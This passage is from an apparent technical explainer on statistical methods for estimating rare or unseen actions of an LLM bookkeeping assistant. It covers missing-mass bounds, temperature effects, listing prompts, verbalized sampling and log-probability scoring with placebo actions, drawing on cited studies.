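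A more basic reason to distrust any such total is that researchers must assume a minimum probability for each category before they can estimate the full number (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). Without that assumption, there could be a thousand further actions, each with a probability of one in a million, and 200 answers would probably look no different. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the tester can't usefully estimate how many actions the unfiltered assistant could take until she decides how rare an action may be and still count. Instead of a total, she would do better to report the eight actions seen, the missing mass with its margin, and the bound on the target option.

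### Predicting what further runs would show

We can more reliably estimate how many new actions another batch of runs would reveal. Orlitsky and colleagues describe how the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Corbet had trapped 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and Toulmin's later formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, up to the number of species trapped 15 times. This gives an estimate of 75 new species.

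The rule needs many categories to work well. In the invoice example, it adds the number of actions seen an odd number of times and subtracts the number seen an even number of times, so it forecasts zero new actions in the next 200 runs. If one run had answered with holding the payment instead of rechecking the order, the forecast would be four. Smoothed versions avoid this instability by giving little or no weight to common categories. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* uses a version that forecasts between 1.2 and 1.7 new actions, depending on a setting, which is at least plausible for a missing mass of 1.5%.

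Orlitsky and colleagues also prove a limit on how far ahead such a forecast can reach. After n runs, a forecast that has to be reliable whatever the underlying probabilities are can cover at most a constant multiple of n log n further runs. The natural logarithm of 200 is about 5, so after 200 runs the tester can reasonably forecast the next few hundred but not the next 20,000.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* goes much further than this with a method called KnowSum, which has a model name theorems or diseases thousands of times, removes invalid answers, merges duplicates, and estimates how many distinct answers a sample 100 times as large would contain. The researchers tested nine models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems in 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each, and its estimated total was 1,189. GPT-3.5 named more (868) but had a lower estimated total (1,064).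 The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's counts falling more steeply from theorems named once to theorems named several times, which suggests that more rare theorems remain unseen. The main result is that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although individual ratios range from 10%, for keywords in a biomedical question-answering task, to 100%, for one small model's diseases.

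The direction of this finding is believable, since the count of distinct answers was still rising after very large samples. The percentages are much less certain. When the researchers hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, the forecasts were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. A factor of 100 is well beyond log n, which is only about 13 even for 600,000 answers. The researchers observe that their estimates level off at a factor of about 80, but the weights in their formula approach fixed values as the factor grows, so the estimates have to level off whether or not the model has run out of theorems.

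KnowSum also estimates the number of items but gives little information about how likely they are. The 487 unseen theorems it estimates for GPT-4o may together account for a tiny part of the probability. A tester who learned that the assistant had 20 unseen actions would still not know whether telling the supplier was one of them.

### Why a higher temperature does not simply reveal the rest

A higher temperature shifts probability towards unlikely tokens, but most of these are unlikely because they make no sense in that position. This limits its usefulness as a simple way to bring out rare actions.

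In an invented example, one token has a probability of 97% at a given step, ten sensible alternatives have 0.1% each (1% in total), and 20,000 senseless tokens have 0.0001% each (2% in total). Increasing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Temperature | Leading token | Ten sensible alternatives together | Senseless tokens together |
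|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 3% | 65% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% | 94% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the sensible alternatives are about three times as likely as before, but nearly two thirds of the draws are nonsense. At 2, the sensible alternatives are becoming less likely again. An answer contains many tokens, and one senseless token can ruin it.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found real distributions with this general shape. They describe two separate faults. The first is poor shape calibration, where a few valid tokens take most of the probability and the other valid tokens sit in a long tail with a great many invalid ones. To measure it, they used tasks for which they knew every valid answer and could compute its exact probability. One task was to write three random digits. All 1,000 strings are equally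 good, yet the small model Olmo-3-7B gave some a probability orders of magnitude higher than others. Raising the temperature made the rare strings more likely, but the probability of something other than three digits grew faster.

The loss grows as an answer gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid answers the model spreads its probability over, divided by the total number of valid answers. They prove a limit for the favourable case where valid tokens always rank first and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly all answers have to be valid, diversity at least halves at each position where the model has a real choice of token, so after ten such positions it is below a thousandth, whatever the temperature.

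The second fault is poor order calibration, meaning that valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones. To test each possible next token, Banayeeanzade and colleagues added it to an unfinished text, let the model complete the text with its most probable tokens, and had a judge model decide whether the result made sense. In a story-writing task with Qwen3.5-35B, they kept finding valid tokens far down the ranking, among many invalid ones. No cutoff can separate the two groups, so top-k and top-p filtering either remove good options or admit bad ones. Restricting just the first two tokens to those labelled valid raised a score for variety of meaning from 0.25 to 0.40, while the best ordinary filter reached 0.33. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better than small ones.

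The ranking is sometimes good. When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B ranked all the valid tokens first, and a filter given the number of valid tokens at each step recovered them perfectly. The ordinary filters did worse because they weren't given that number. An email to the supplier is more like the story than the list of states, since it can begin in many ways and nobody could say in advance which openings are valid.

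*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains a further limitation of temperature. A tester would ideally flatten the probabilities of whole answers, so that rare but coherent ones became more common while the ranking by probability stayed the same. The usual temperature setting changes each token's probabilities separately, which is not equivalent, and exact sampling from flattened whole answers is computationally infeasible. The paper suggests drawing a large pool of answers and selecting a small group that are both probable and unlike one another. This would save the tester some reading, but the selection can't contain an action that is missing from the pool, and she can't use it to estimate rates because it doesn't reflect how often the assistant does each thing.

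A few hundred runs at a moderately higher temperature are still worth making as a separate test. If the assistant tells the supplier in even one coherent answer, the option is available at that temperature. The tester should not add these runs to the original 200, because the formulas above all require every run to have the same probabilities. When she works out a bound, she should count only the coherent answers.

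### Concentration after post-training

Independent samples also repeat each other simply because nothing in the sampling process discourages it. In ten runs, the model may ask the manager every time, in slightly different words. This doesn't violate any of the statistical assumptions, but the tester learns nothing new from most of her runs.

Post-training seems to make the problem worse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines studies that replace survey respondents with models, using one call per simulated person. It finds that instruction-tuned models can describe a spread of answers but don't reproduce it across separate calls. The fault is visible in the logits, before any token is drawn, and the paper attributes it to the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues are more cautious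 about the cause and list pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and safety training as possible contributors. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city in the world.

A low rate for an action in the bookkeeping assistant's runs is therefore poor evidence about whether the model could describe that action or recognise it as reasonable. An assistant that asks the manager in nearly every run may still be able to estimate that a third of bookkeepers would write to the supplier. More runs may not help much, because a model can go 1,000 tries without giving an answer it has learned.

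### Whether samples tilt towards the ideal

The samples may also be skewed in one direction. GPT-4's lean towards ideal values for everyday quantities, described in the first section, may largely reflect a habit of giving small numbers. Sivaprasad and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with an invented hobby, "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, and asked for the first number that came to mind. GPT-4's answers averaged 46.7 when the prompt said that glubbing was healthy and graded longer hours higher, and 36.5 when it said that glubbing was harmful and graded shorter hours higher.

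GPT-4 could still report the true average correctly in both cases, so it had not misread the data. Without grades, its samples did not differ significantly from the averages it reported, and randomly assigned grades produced no significant shift either. A general preference for small numbers would have shifted the samples in these controls too. However, the effect was uneven, at about 2 hours in one direction and 8 in the other. The prompt for the healthy version also stated that the more hours of glubbing, the better, so GPT-4 may have been responding to a hint about what the questioner wanted to hear.

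Sivaprasad and colleagues first posted this work in 2024 and published a revised version at a computational linguistics conference in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025). A web summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), leaves open whether the ideals come from the pretraining text or from later training on human feedback. It also reports that early attempts to remove the tilt with prompts did not fully remove it. The tilt is still an early finding, particularly for actions, since the 2024 sampling experiments dealt with numbers.

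If it does extend to actions, the assistant's answers would overrepresent whatever it treats as good bookkeeping. This would inflate the count for asking the manager and reduce the count for quietly paying as billed. The count for telling the supplier could go either way, depending on whether the model treats this as honesty or as giving away the company's money. The tester can check for this bias by asking, in separate sets of fresh conversations, what bookkeeping assistants usually do in this situation and what they should ideally do. If the 200 runs resemble the answers about ideal behavior more than those about usual behavior, she has some reason to suspect that the actions missing from her sample are ones the model treats as improper.

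## Asking the model to list every alternative

The 200 separate runs mostly repeated two actions. The tester can get more variety from fewer answers with a listing prompt, which asks for several options at once. The model has the earlier items in its context as it writes each new one, so it can avoid repeating them.

In a separate run, the probability of an action is p(action | context). In a list, the probability of the item in position k is

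p(item k | context, listing prompt, items 1 to k − 1)

The earlier items make the list more varied, but the model also responds to the listing prompt, so the list can include options that the model would not otherwise have considered.

### Five ways to ask

| Method | Sample prompt | What later items depend on | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | "List ten different things you could do next." | Earlier items and the number requested | At ten items |
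| Open list | "List every action you could take next that you can think of." | Earlier items | When the model ends the list |
| One more at a time | "These actions are already on the list: … Name one more, or write 'none'." | Earlier items, which the tester pastes into each request | At "none", or after three repeats in a row |
| Verbalized sampling | "List the actions you could take next, with the probability that you would take each." | Earlier items and their stated probabilities | When the model ends the list |
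| Short plans first | "In one line, say how you would handle this invoice." Later: "Carry out this plan: …" | Nothing, if each plan comes from a new conversation | After a number of plans fixed in advance |

The tester should ask for the list in new conversations that contain the same system prompt and documents as the 200 runs. She shouldn't then have the assistant process the invoice in the same conversation, because the list would be part of the context for its action.

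A model may end an open list before it runs out of options. Liu and colleagues asked 23 models for all the answers they could think of to open-ended questions. The average list length ranged from 4 to 14 items across models (7.4 for GPT-5.4), and repeating the request kept producing new answers. Asking for one more answer at a time gets past this early stop, but it is slower, and the model has no easy way to finish unless the prompt includes the word "none".

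Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and others proposed verbalized sampling in 2025 to get more varied answers. A tester who uses it has to specify what the probabilities refer to, because a request for "probabilities" alone could mean how often the assistant would take each action, how often bookkeepers do, or how suitable the action is.

A one-line plan is quicker to read than a full email and still shows what the assistant would do. Asking for short plans also steers the model towards varying the action rather than the wording. The model can write all the plans in one list, but later plans then depend on earlier ones.

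### How much more a list finds

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues compared separate runs, open lists and one-at-a-time requests in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025). They had five Qwen3 models give several solutions to each grade-school maths problem, then reduced every solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. They measured variety as the share of distinct steps among all the steps in a set of solutions. This was 31–48% for separate runs, 56–65% for lists and 56–80% for solutions requested one at a time.

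The paper describes the budgets as matched, but the models chose the length of their own lists and gave only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions on average, compared with 4.2 to 5 for the other methods. Smaller sets contain fewer repeats. Two identical solutions would score 50% on this measure, while five would score 20%, so part of the advantage of lists may come from being shorter. The one-at-a-time result doesn't have this problem.

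When each new solution had to differ from the earlier ones, accuracy fell by at most four percentage points for four of the models, but from 94% to 73% for Qwen3-14B. Troshin and colleagues note that some of these losses may come from answers their software could not read. The experiment shows that seeing earlier answers makes later ones more varied, but since the solutions were mostly different routes to the same number, it does not show that lists reach rare actions.

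Liu and colleagues tested coverage directly, using 23 questions, each with a known set of correct answers, such as the days of the week. They repeated a listing prompt until they had the required number of answers, then calculated the share of correct answers that appeared at least once.

| Model and prompt | 1 answer | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, open list | 6% | 48% | 67% | 89% | 92% | 97% |
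| Llama 8B, verbalized sampling | 6% | 48% | 67% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, open list | 6% | 48% | 67% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, verbalized sampling | 6% | 47% | 62% | 84% | 87% | 92% |

The low figures on the left probably reflect the small number of answers more than what the models knew, because ten answers can cover at most a fifth of a set of 50. After the first 50 answers, additional answers added much less coverage, and Llama's last 950 added only eight percentage points.

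A decision about an invoice has no official set of answers, so it is closer to the open-ended questions that Liu and colleagues also tried. They scored the answers to these as a percentage of what 200 distinct, top-quality answers would earn. Llama reached 16% after 100 answers and 26% after 200, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who keeps asking for more alternatives will therefore probably keep getting them, and has to decide for herself when new ones no longer matter.

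Lists were also more varied than single answers on open-ended questions from real users. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each question and asked it 50 times for one answer, they got 14 distinct answers on average. Fifty answers taken from lists included 28 distinct ones. However, a scoring model rated the list answers lower, at an average of 3.7 out of ten compared with 4.9 for the single answers.

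Stating probabilities added little or nothing in these tests, and GPT-4o covered less when it stated them. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that plain list prompting often gave more variety than verbalized sampling in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The inventors of verbalized sampling had reported the opposite. Geng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, while earlier tests had used about 8 to 32.

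Their own method extends the idea of planning first. The model names the decisions that will shape its answer and lists options for the first one. A random number generator picks an option, and the model then lists options for the next decision in light of that pick. On open-ended chat requests to Opus 4.8, about 55 responses produced this way were as varied as 256 from list prompting. Picking at random from lists of complete plans scored 7.6, against 10.6 for this method, on a measure that roughly counts the different responses in a set of 128. One reason may be that early picks bring up later options that a general list would miss. For example, gladiators become an obvious choice once a story is set in ancient Rome.

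For the invoice, the decisions might be whom to contact, how much to pay and when. The list for "whom to contact" would almost certainly include the supplier, even if the assistant would not have thought of writing to it. The method is therefore useful for building a reference list, but it is a poor way to find out what the assistant considers.

### Options created by the question

The same worry applies to every listing prompt, though less strongly. In a list of ten, "tell the supplier" could fill one of the last places only because options involving the manager, the legal team and the purchase order are already listed.

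Liu and colleagues found signs that models pad their lists. Later answers in a list were worse on average and varied more in quality. On another set of open-ended questions, listed answers were about a third as long as answers given on their own. Asking for a fixed number of options makes padding more likely, because the model has to reach that number even if it has fewer reasonable options.

Studies of people have the same difficulty. In *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space*, Dracheva and Phillips gave participants three minutes to list what someone could do in situations such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport, and paid them extra for every option after the seventh. People typically listed 7 to 10 options and tended to take longer over the later ones. A driver whose car had actually broken down might well call a taxi after thinking of two or three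 options.

The tester can check for padding by asking for three, five and ten options in separate conversations. If telling the supplier appears even in the list of three, it is unlikely to be filler. She can also run the listing prompt on an invoice that matches its purchase order. If the assistant suggests contacting the supplier just as often there, the suggestion has little to do with the undercharge. Both checks still ask for alternatives, so even an option that passes both may never come up during ordinary work.

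### Why a model may describe what it does not do

Another possible explanation for an option that appears in lists but never in runs is that it was available to the model all along, but the concentration after post-training, described in the previous section, kept it out of the runs.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far models' answers depart from distributions the models can describe. In one experiment, GPT-4o was told in 200 separate calls at temperature 1 to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A every time. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B every time. But when asked for 20 answers in a single list, or for the probabilities themselves, it got the proportions nearly right.

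They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and observed probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Answering A every time gives ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five sets of target probabilities, the average error was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for both lists and stated probabilities. None of the seven methods tried for correcting the separate calls, including showing the model examples and telling it about its bias, reduced the average error below 0.43.

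The error depended on the length of the list. With one item, it was as large as in separate calls (0.30 to 0.60, depending on the target), but with 20 items it was at most 0.08. The model seems to compose the list as a whole, since the order of the 20 items was almost the same in all ten lists for each target. The items are therefore not independent draws, so the tester can't use them in the missing-mass estimate from the previous section.

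Five other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Their error exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests with separate calls, but never exceeded 0.05 when they wrote lists. GPT-5.4 came closer than most with separate calls. In one test, it answered A in 77% of calls when the target was 70%.

These experiments make describing look easier than it usually is, because the prompt states the proportions and the model only has to reproduce them. The researchers therefore tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys as well, where it had to know or guess how people had answered. Its average error was 0.22 when it described the spread of opinion in one call, and 0.46 when it gave one answer for each of 100 simulated people. The second method did worse even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate.

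The researchers tested their proposed cause, post-training, by comparing models before and after it. In three model families, the error was larger after instruction tuning, rising from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at each stage of training, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. More pretraining on ordinary material did not have this effect. The researchers also kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of the weight changes from tuning they applied to two models. The error broadly rose as they applied more. They attribute this to training that rewards one answer at a time, which favours repeating the best answer.

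This is good evidence that tuning contributes to the gap, but the before-and-after comparisons cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and don't isolate which part of tuning is responsible. The gap may also narrow. *Sample What You Say* (2026) is about training models to sample the distributions they state. It points out that making answers more varied isn't enough, since they must also match the stated proportions.

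In the invoice example, suppose the assistant uses verbalized sampling and puts a 15% probability on telling the supplier, although it never did so in 200 runs. The 95% upper bound on how often it does so, based on those runs, is still 1.5%. The 15% may be the assistant's estimate of what bookkeepers do, or a poor forecast of its own conduct. The opinion study doesn't establish that telling the supplier was available but suppressed, because its prompts supplied the possible answers or, in the surveys, the answer scale, whereas the assistant had to come up with the action itself.

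A list of alternatives shows which options the model can produce on request, but not whether it was already considering them before it was asked.

### What an item's position shows

The tester asks for ten options in each of 20 new conversations, using the system prompt that tells the assistant to settle discrepancies before it pays. The 17 lists in the first section came from the earlier prompt. All figures are illustrative.

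| Candidate action | Runs in which the assistant does it (of 200) | Lists that include it (of 20) | Median position in those lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager | 121 | 20 | 1 |
| Recheck the purchase order | 58 | 18 | 3 |
| Hold the payment | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| Pay as billed | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Tell the supplier | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| End the supplier's contract | 0 | 4 | 9 |

"Tell the supplier" appears in 6 of 20 lists, with a median position of 7. If the lists are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 12% to 54%. The late position suggests that the assistant turns to the option after more obvious ones, but the evidence is weak. With only six positions, the median would be 7 or higher about a quarter of the time even if the item were equally likely to land in any of the ten places.

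Ending the contract makes no sense as a response to a supplier that has charged too little, yet it appears in four lists, which suggests that the assistant pads its answers. Telling the supplier appears only slightly more often and slightly earlier in the lists, so the tester has little reason from these lists to treat it as more than filler. She would have better evidence if telling the supplier appeared in most lists, or in lists of only three options.

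The order of a model's list may not show which options it considered first, even though people tend to name their best options first. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) compared the order of people's options with that of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 often returned to kinds of option it had already covered, while people moved on more steadily. GPT-4 returned less often than people did and spent less time on each kind. The paper is a short abstract and gives no figures, but its findings are a reason not to assume that a model's list follows a human order. A model may also have learned to put the safest or most conventional suggestion first, even if it would choose a different one itself.

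The tester shouldn't rely on the assistant to pick an action from its own list, because position can also influence the pick. When Geng and colleagues told Opus 4.8 to choose at random from options it had listed, its choices clustered in the middle of the list. Its final answers were about half as varied as when a random number generator chose.

### Using lists alongside samples

Lists are most informative when compared with the sampled actions. In the first section's example, the lists mostly leave out paying as billed, so a tester who relied on them would probably overlook a fault that had already occurred in the sampled runs. The assistant named telling the supplier in 6 of 20 ten-item lists but did it in none of 200 runs, which makes that option a candidate for further tests. The tester should report these two results separately.

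The tester should also repeat the request in several wordings, since repeating the same words may produce much the same list. In the opinion study, four smaller models answered open-ended survey questions, such as what the country's most important problem is. Using ten paraphrases of each question made the answers considerably more varied on average, while changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The paraphrases helped most where the original wording had produced the least variety. For the invoice, the tester could alternate between "What could you do next?" and "What are the possible ways to handle this?", as long as no version mentions the supplier as someone to contact.

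Finally, she can ask for unsuitable options: "List actions that are possible here but that you think would be wrong or out of place." This invites the assistant to include actions it would normally leave out, such as paying as billed and saying nothing. If telling the supplier appears mainly in these lists, the assistant can produce the option but may regard it as improper. The company could then test an instruction that permits the assistant to contact suppliers about errors in the company's favour. These lists need the same caution as the others. A model asked for unsuitable actions will supply some, and it may call an action unsuitable only because the prompt asked for one.

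## Ranking candidate actions by the probability the model gives them

In both the runs and the lists, the assistant had to come up with the idea of telling the supplier on its own. The tester can instead write the action down and measure the probability the model gives it. She can do this for any action she can think of, even one that random sampling would rarely produce.

She gives the model the usual system prompt and documents, then the words "Next step:", then the text of one action. The model computes a probability for each token of that text, and she adds up the logarithms:

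log P(a | x) = Σ_t log P(a_t | x, a_1 … a_(t−1))

Here x is the context, a is the text of the action, and a_t is its t-th token. She scores each action separately. The invoice figures are again illustrative. The last action is a placebo, an irrelevant action she scores to see what a meaningless score looks like.

| Action | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager | 3 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
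| Do nothing | 2 | −7.0 | −3.5 |
| Hold the payment until the purchase order has been checked | 10 | −12.0 | −1.2 |
| Email the supplier to point out the error | 9 | −14.4 | −1.6 |
| Repaint the office (placebo) | 3 | −21.0 | −7.0 |

These are natural logarithms, so −3.0 is a probability of about 5% and −14.4 is about one in 1.8 million. Each increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

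By total log-probability, "Do nothing" comes second, well ahead of holding the payment. Yet in the 200 runs with this system prompt, the assistant held the payment 12 times and never did nothing. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because in the runs the assistant used its tools and here it names a step. But the wording alone could explain the conflict. If each text describes exactly one action, then

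P(text) = P(action) × P(wording | action)

"Do nothing" is a stock phrase with few alternative wordings, but there are thousands of ways to say that a payment should wait, so any one ten-token version gets a tiny share of that action's probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) also relates a text's probability to the message behind it, but for simplicity it treats the choice of wording as part of the message. The tester can't do that, because different wordings of one action have to count as the same candidate.

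The tester has to score the whole text. Scoring only the first token would be quicker, but it can't always identify the action, since "Email" could begin a message to the manager or to someone else. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested several shortcuts that rank answers using only the scores the model computes before it writes anything. On a set of school science questions, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B got 92% right when it wrote out its answers and 35–39% with the shortcuts.

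### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the wording problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model would be more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't among the options. Since probabilities add up to one, any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath", although both express the right idea. For the same reason, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

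Wording can have a large effect on probability. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely. In the invoice example, the log-probabilities of holding the payment and emailing the supplier differ by only 2.4, so different wording could reverse their order.

Still, two paraphrases need not score the same. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing and carry different amounts of information. For example, "Email the supplier to point out the error" specifies a channel and a purpose that "Contact the supplier" leaves open, and a more specific text should be less likely.

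### Dividing by length

Every extra token can only lower the total, so long descriptions start at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens n:

average score = (1/n) × log P(a | x)

In the example, this moves "Do nothing" from second place to fourth, behind holding the payment and emailing the supplier. The new ranking is closer to what the assistant does.

The average is also biased, because adding predictable words raises it. Suppose the tester extends the supplier action to "Email the supplier to point out the error on its invoice to us", and each of the five new tokens adds −0.2. The total falls to −15.4, but the average rises from −1.6 to −1.1, and the action now ranks above holding the payment. The longer text describes the same act and is less probable, so its higher rank results only from the averaging.

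### Subtracting the score in a neutral context

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction. They compare the text's probability in the real context with its probability in a neutral one, which sets up the same kind of answer but leaves out the facts of the case:

corrected score = log P(a | x) − log P(a | x_neutral)

This removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. For the invoice, the neutral context could be "You are a bookkeeping assistant. Next step:".

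| Action | With the invoice | Neutral context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager | −3.0 | −6.5 | +3.5 |
| Do nothing | −7.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Hold the payment until the purchase order has been checked | −12.0 | −20.0 | +8.0 |
| Email the supplier to point out the error | −14.4 | −23.4 | +9.0 |
| Repaint the office (placebo) | −21.0 | −19.0 | −2.0 |

Emailing the supplier now ranks first. The difference measures how much the documents raised the probability of the text, not how likely the assistant is to act on it. Even after the rise, this wording has a probability of one in 1.8 million. Part of the rise may occur just because the word "supplier" appears in the documents. The tester can remove that part by using an invoice that matches its purchase order as the neutral context.

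Holtzman and colleagues compared these scores on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The neutral-context correction was best or joint best on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, the correction was most accurate on common-sense questions (67%, against 61% for the total and 57% for the average), but it reached 54% at choosing the ending of a passage, where the average reached 77%. The total was best on easy science questions.

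They attribute the gains to removing the competition between wordings, and they tested this by reversing the questions. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", so that the scored text was the same for every option and no wordings competed. If competition had been the main problem, the plain total should have done much better on the reversed questions. Its average accuracy over the eight models rose only from 71.9% to 72.7%, and its accuracy fell for three of them. The neutral-context correction averaged 74.8% on the original questions. Wordings do compete, as the Canada example shows, but this probably explains only part of the correction's success.

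Later results are less favourable. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained small English and Spanish models on the same texts, translated for the Spanish models, so that both should have learned the same facts. On a science test, the plain total put the English model 5.3 points ahead. Dividing the total by the number of tokens widened the gap to 8.0 points, and subtracting the score without the question narrowed it only to 4.4. When the models wrote their answers instead, the gap disappeared. The paper also cites a 2023 finding by Wiegreffe and others that this kind of correction is unreliable and can make instruction-tuned models, such as the bookkeeping assistant, less accurate.

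### Adding up paraphrases

A more direct remedy is to score several wordings and add their probabilities:

log P(category) = log Σ_w P(w | x)

The sum runs over the wordings w that belong to the same action category. Suppose "Write to the supplier about the undercharge" scores −14.9 and "Let the supplier know its invoice is too low" scores −15.2. Together with the original wording, which scored −14.4, they give the category a score of −13.7. The tester must convert the logarithms back into probabilities before adding them.

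Using three wordings raises the category's log probability only a little. To raise it to −12.0, equal to the single wording for holding the payment, she would need eleven wordings as probable as the first. She would also have to include paraphrases of the other actions, or the comparison would favour the supplier.

If she could include every possible wording, the sum of their probabilities would be the rate at which the assistant names this action, which repeated sampling estimates directly. With a partial list, the sum is a lower bound on that rate. Her three wordings have a combined log probability of −13.7, so the rate is at least one in 900,000 for answers in this format. If 200 sampled one-line answers had never named the supplier, the upper bound would be 1.5%, so the two methods together would leave a very wide range.

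Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe this sum for models in general and note that assigning texts to events is often difficult. When a model predicts a coin toss, for example, it's unclear which event "probably heads" belongs to. It's similarly unclear which action "Email the manager, and perhaps the supplier" belongs to. Texts can also overlap. The probability of "Email the supplier" includes that of every longer answer beginning with those words, so adding the probability of "Email the supplier to point out the error" would count some answers twice. The tester avoids this by including the end-of-answer marker in each text she scores.

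Janeiro and colleagues use only the best-scoring wording of each option instead of the sum, because they wanted to know whether a model recognises a fact in any form, and one good wording is enough for that. Using up to six wordings per option, they reduced the false gaps between their matched models by 14% to 96%, depending on the test. All options need a similar number of wordings, because the best of six will usually beat a single attempt. When they gave extra wordings only to the right answers, the smallest model's accuracy on easy science questions rose by about eight points. A tester who polished the wording of only the supplier action could similarly produce the result she was looking for.

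### Asking for "True"

The tester can avoid comparing different texts altogether by asking the model for a verdict. She shows it the invoice and a proposed step, asks whether the step is suitable, and measures the probability that the answer is "True":

score = P("True" | x, a, question)

The scored text is one word for every action, so length and competing wordings no longer distort the result directly. But this measures something different, since the model could judge that emailing the supplier is entirely suitable and still never do it. The result may also depend on whether the model is asked "Is this suitable?" or "Would you do this?"

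*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares models' verdicts with their probabilities. In one experiment, Hu and Levy measured the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", then again after a question asking which word was most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. The six models tested, all from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, did not, which is the divergence mentioned in the first section. Across four kinds of task, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking the model. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

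Later work suggests that the gap depends on the model's size. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. They compared measuring probabilities directly with asking the model questions about language. They also compared having the model choose among supplied answers with having it produce its own. The easier format usually gave better results, but its advantage was smaller for larger models. This decrease was statistically significant in three of four areas. Pasternak's 2026 study of emphasis, described in the first section, even found that some larger models did far better when asked questions than when scored by their probabilities.

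All these studies had the right answers, so they could show that one method was better. The invoice case has no known right answer, so a tester who finds a low probability alongside a verdict of "True" should report them as two separate results.

### Why every score needs a placebo

The model gives some probability to every text, including "Repaint the office". Even with these corrections, a score therefore shows only how well an action's text fits the context compared with other texts, not whether the model considered the action.

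If the tester counted any action with a total above −20 as considered, emailing the supplier would pass and repainting the office would fail, as she might hope. But "Eat lunch" might also pass because it is short and common, and a sensible step that takes 30 tokens to describe would probably fail. The model's ranking also mixes valid and invalid continuations (see the section on repeated sampling), so no cutoff is likely to separate them cleanly.

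Placebo actions make the threshold less arbitrary, provided they resemble the target option. If the target is a nine-token sentence about a supplier, "Email the supplier to ask about its summer party" is a better placebo than "Repaint the office" because it has the same form and topic but is unrelated to the undercharge. The tester might write 20 such sentences and find that the target option scores higher than all of them. If the target were no different in kind from the placebos, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 21, so it would come first by chance about 5% of the time. With only three placebos, it would come first 25% of the time.

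An option that beats its placebos fits the situation, but this doesn't show that the model considered it, because a text about pointing out an error will suit almost any document that contains one. Comparing scores with and without the facts also tests the method itself. Holtzman and colleagues scored answers without showing the model the question. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, this did at least as well as most of the scores computed with the question, so those scores evidently made little use of it. Similarly, if the tester's ranking of actions stays the same when she removes the invoice, the ranking doesn't depend on the invoice.

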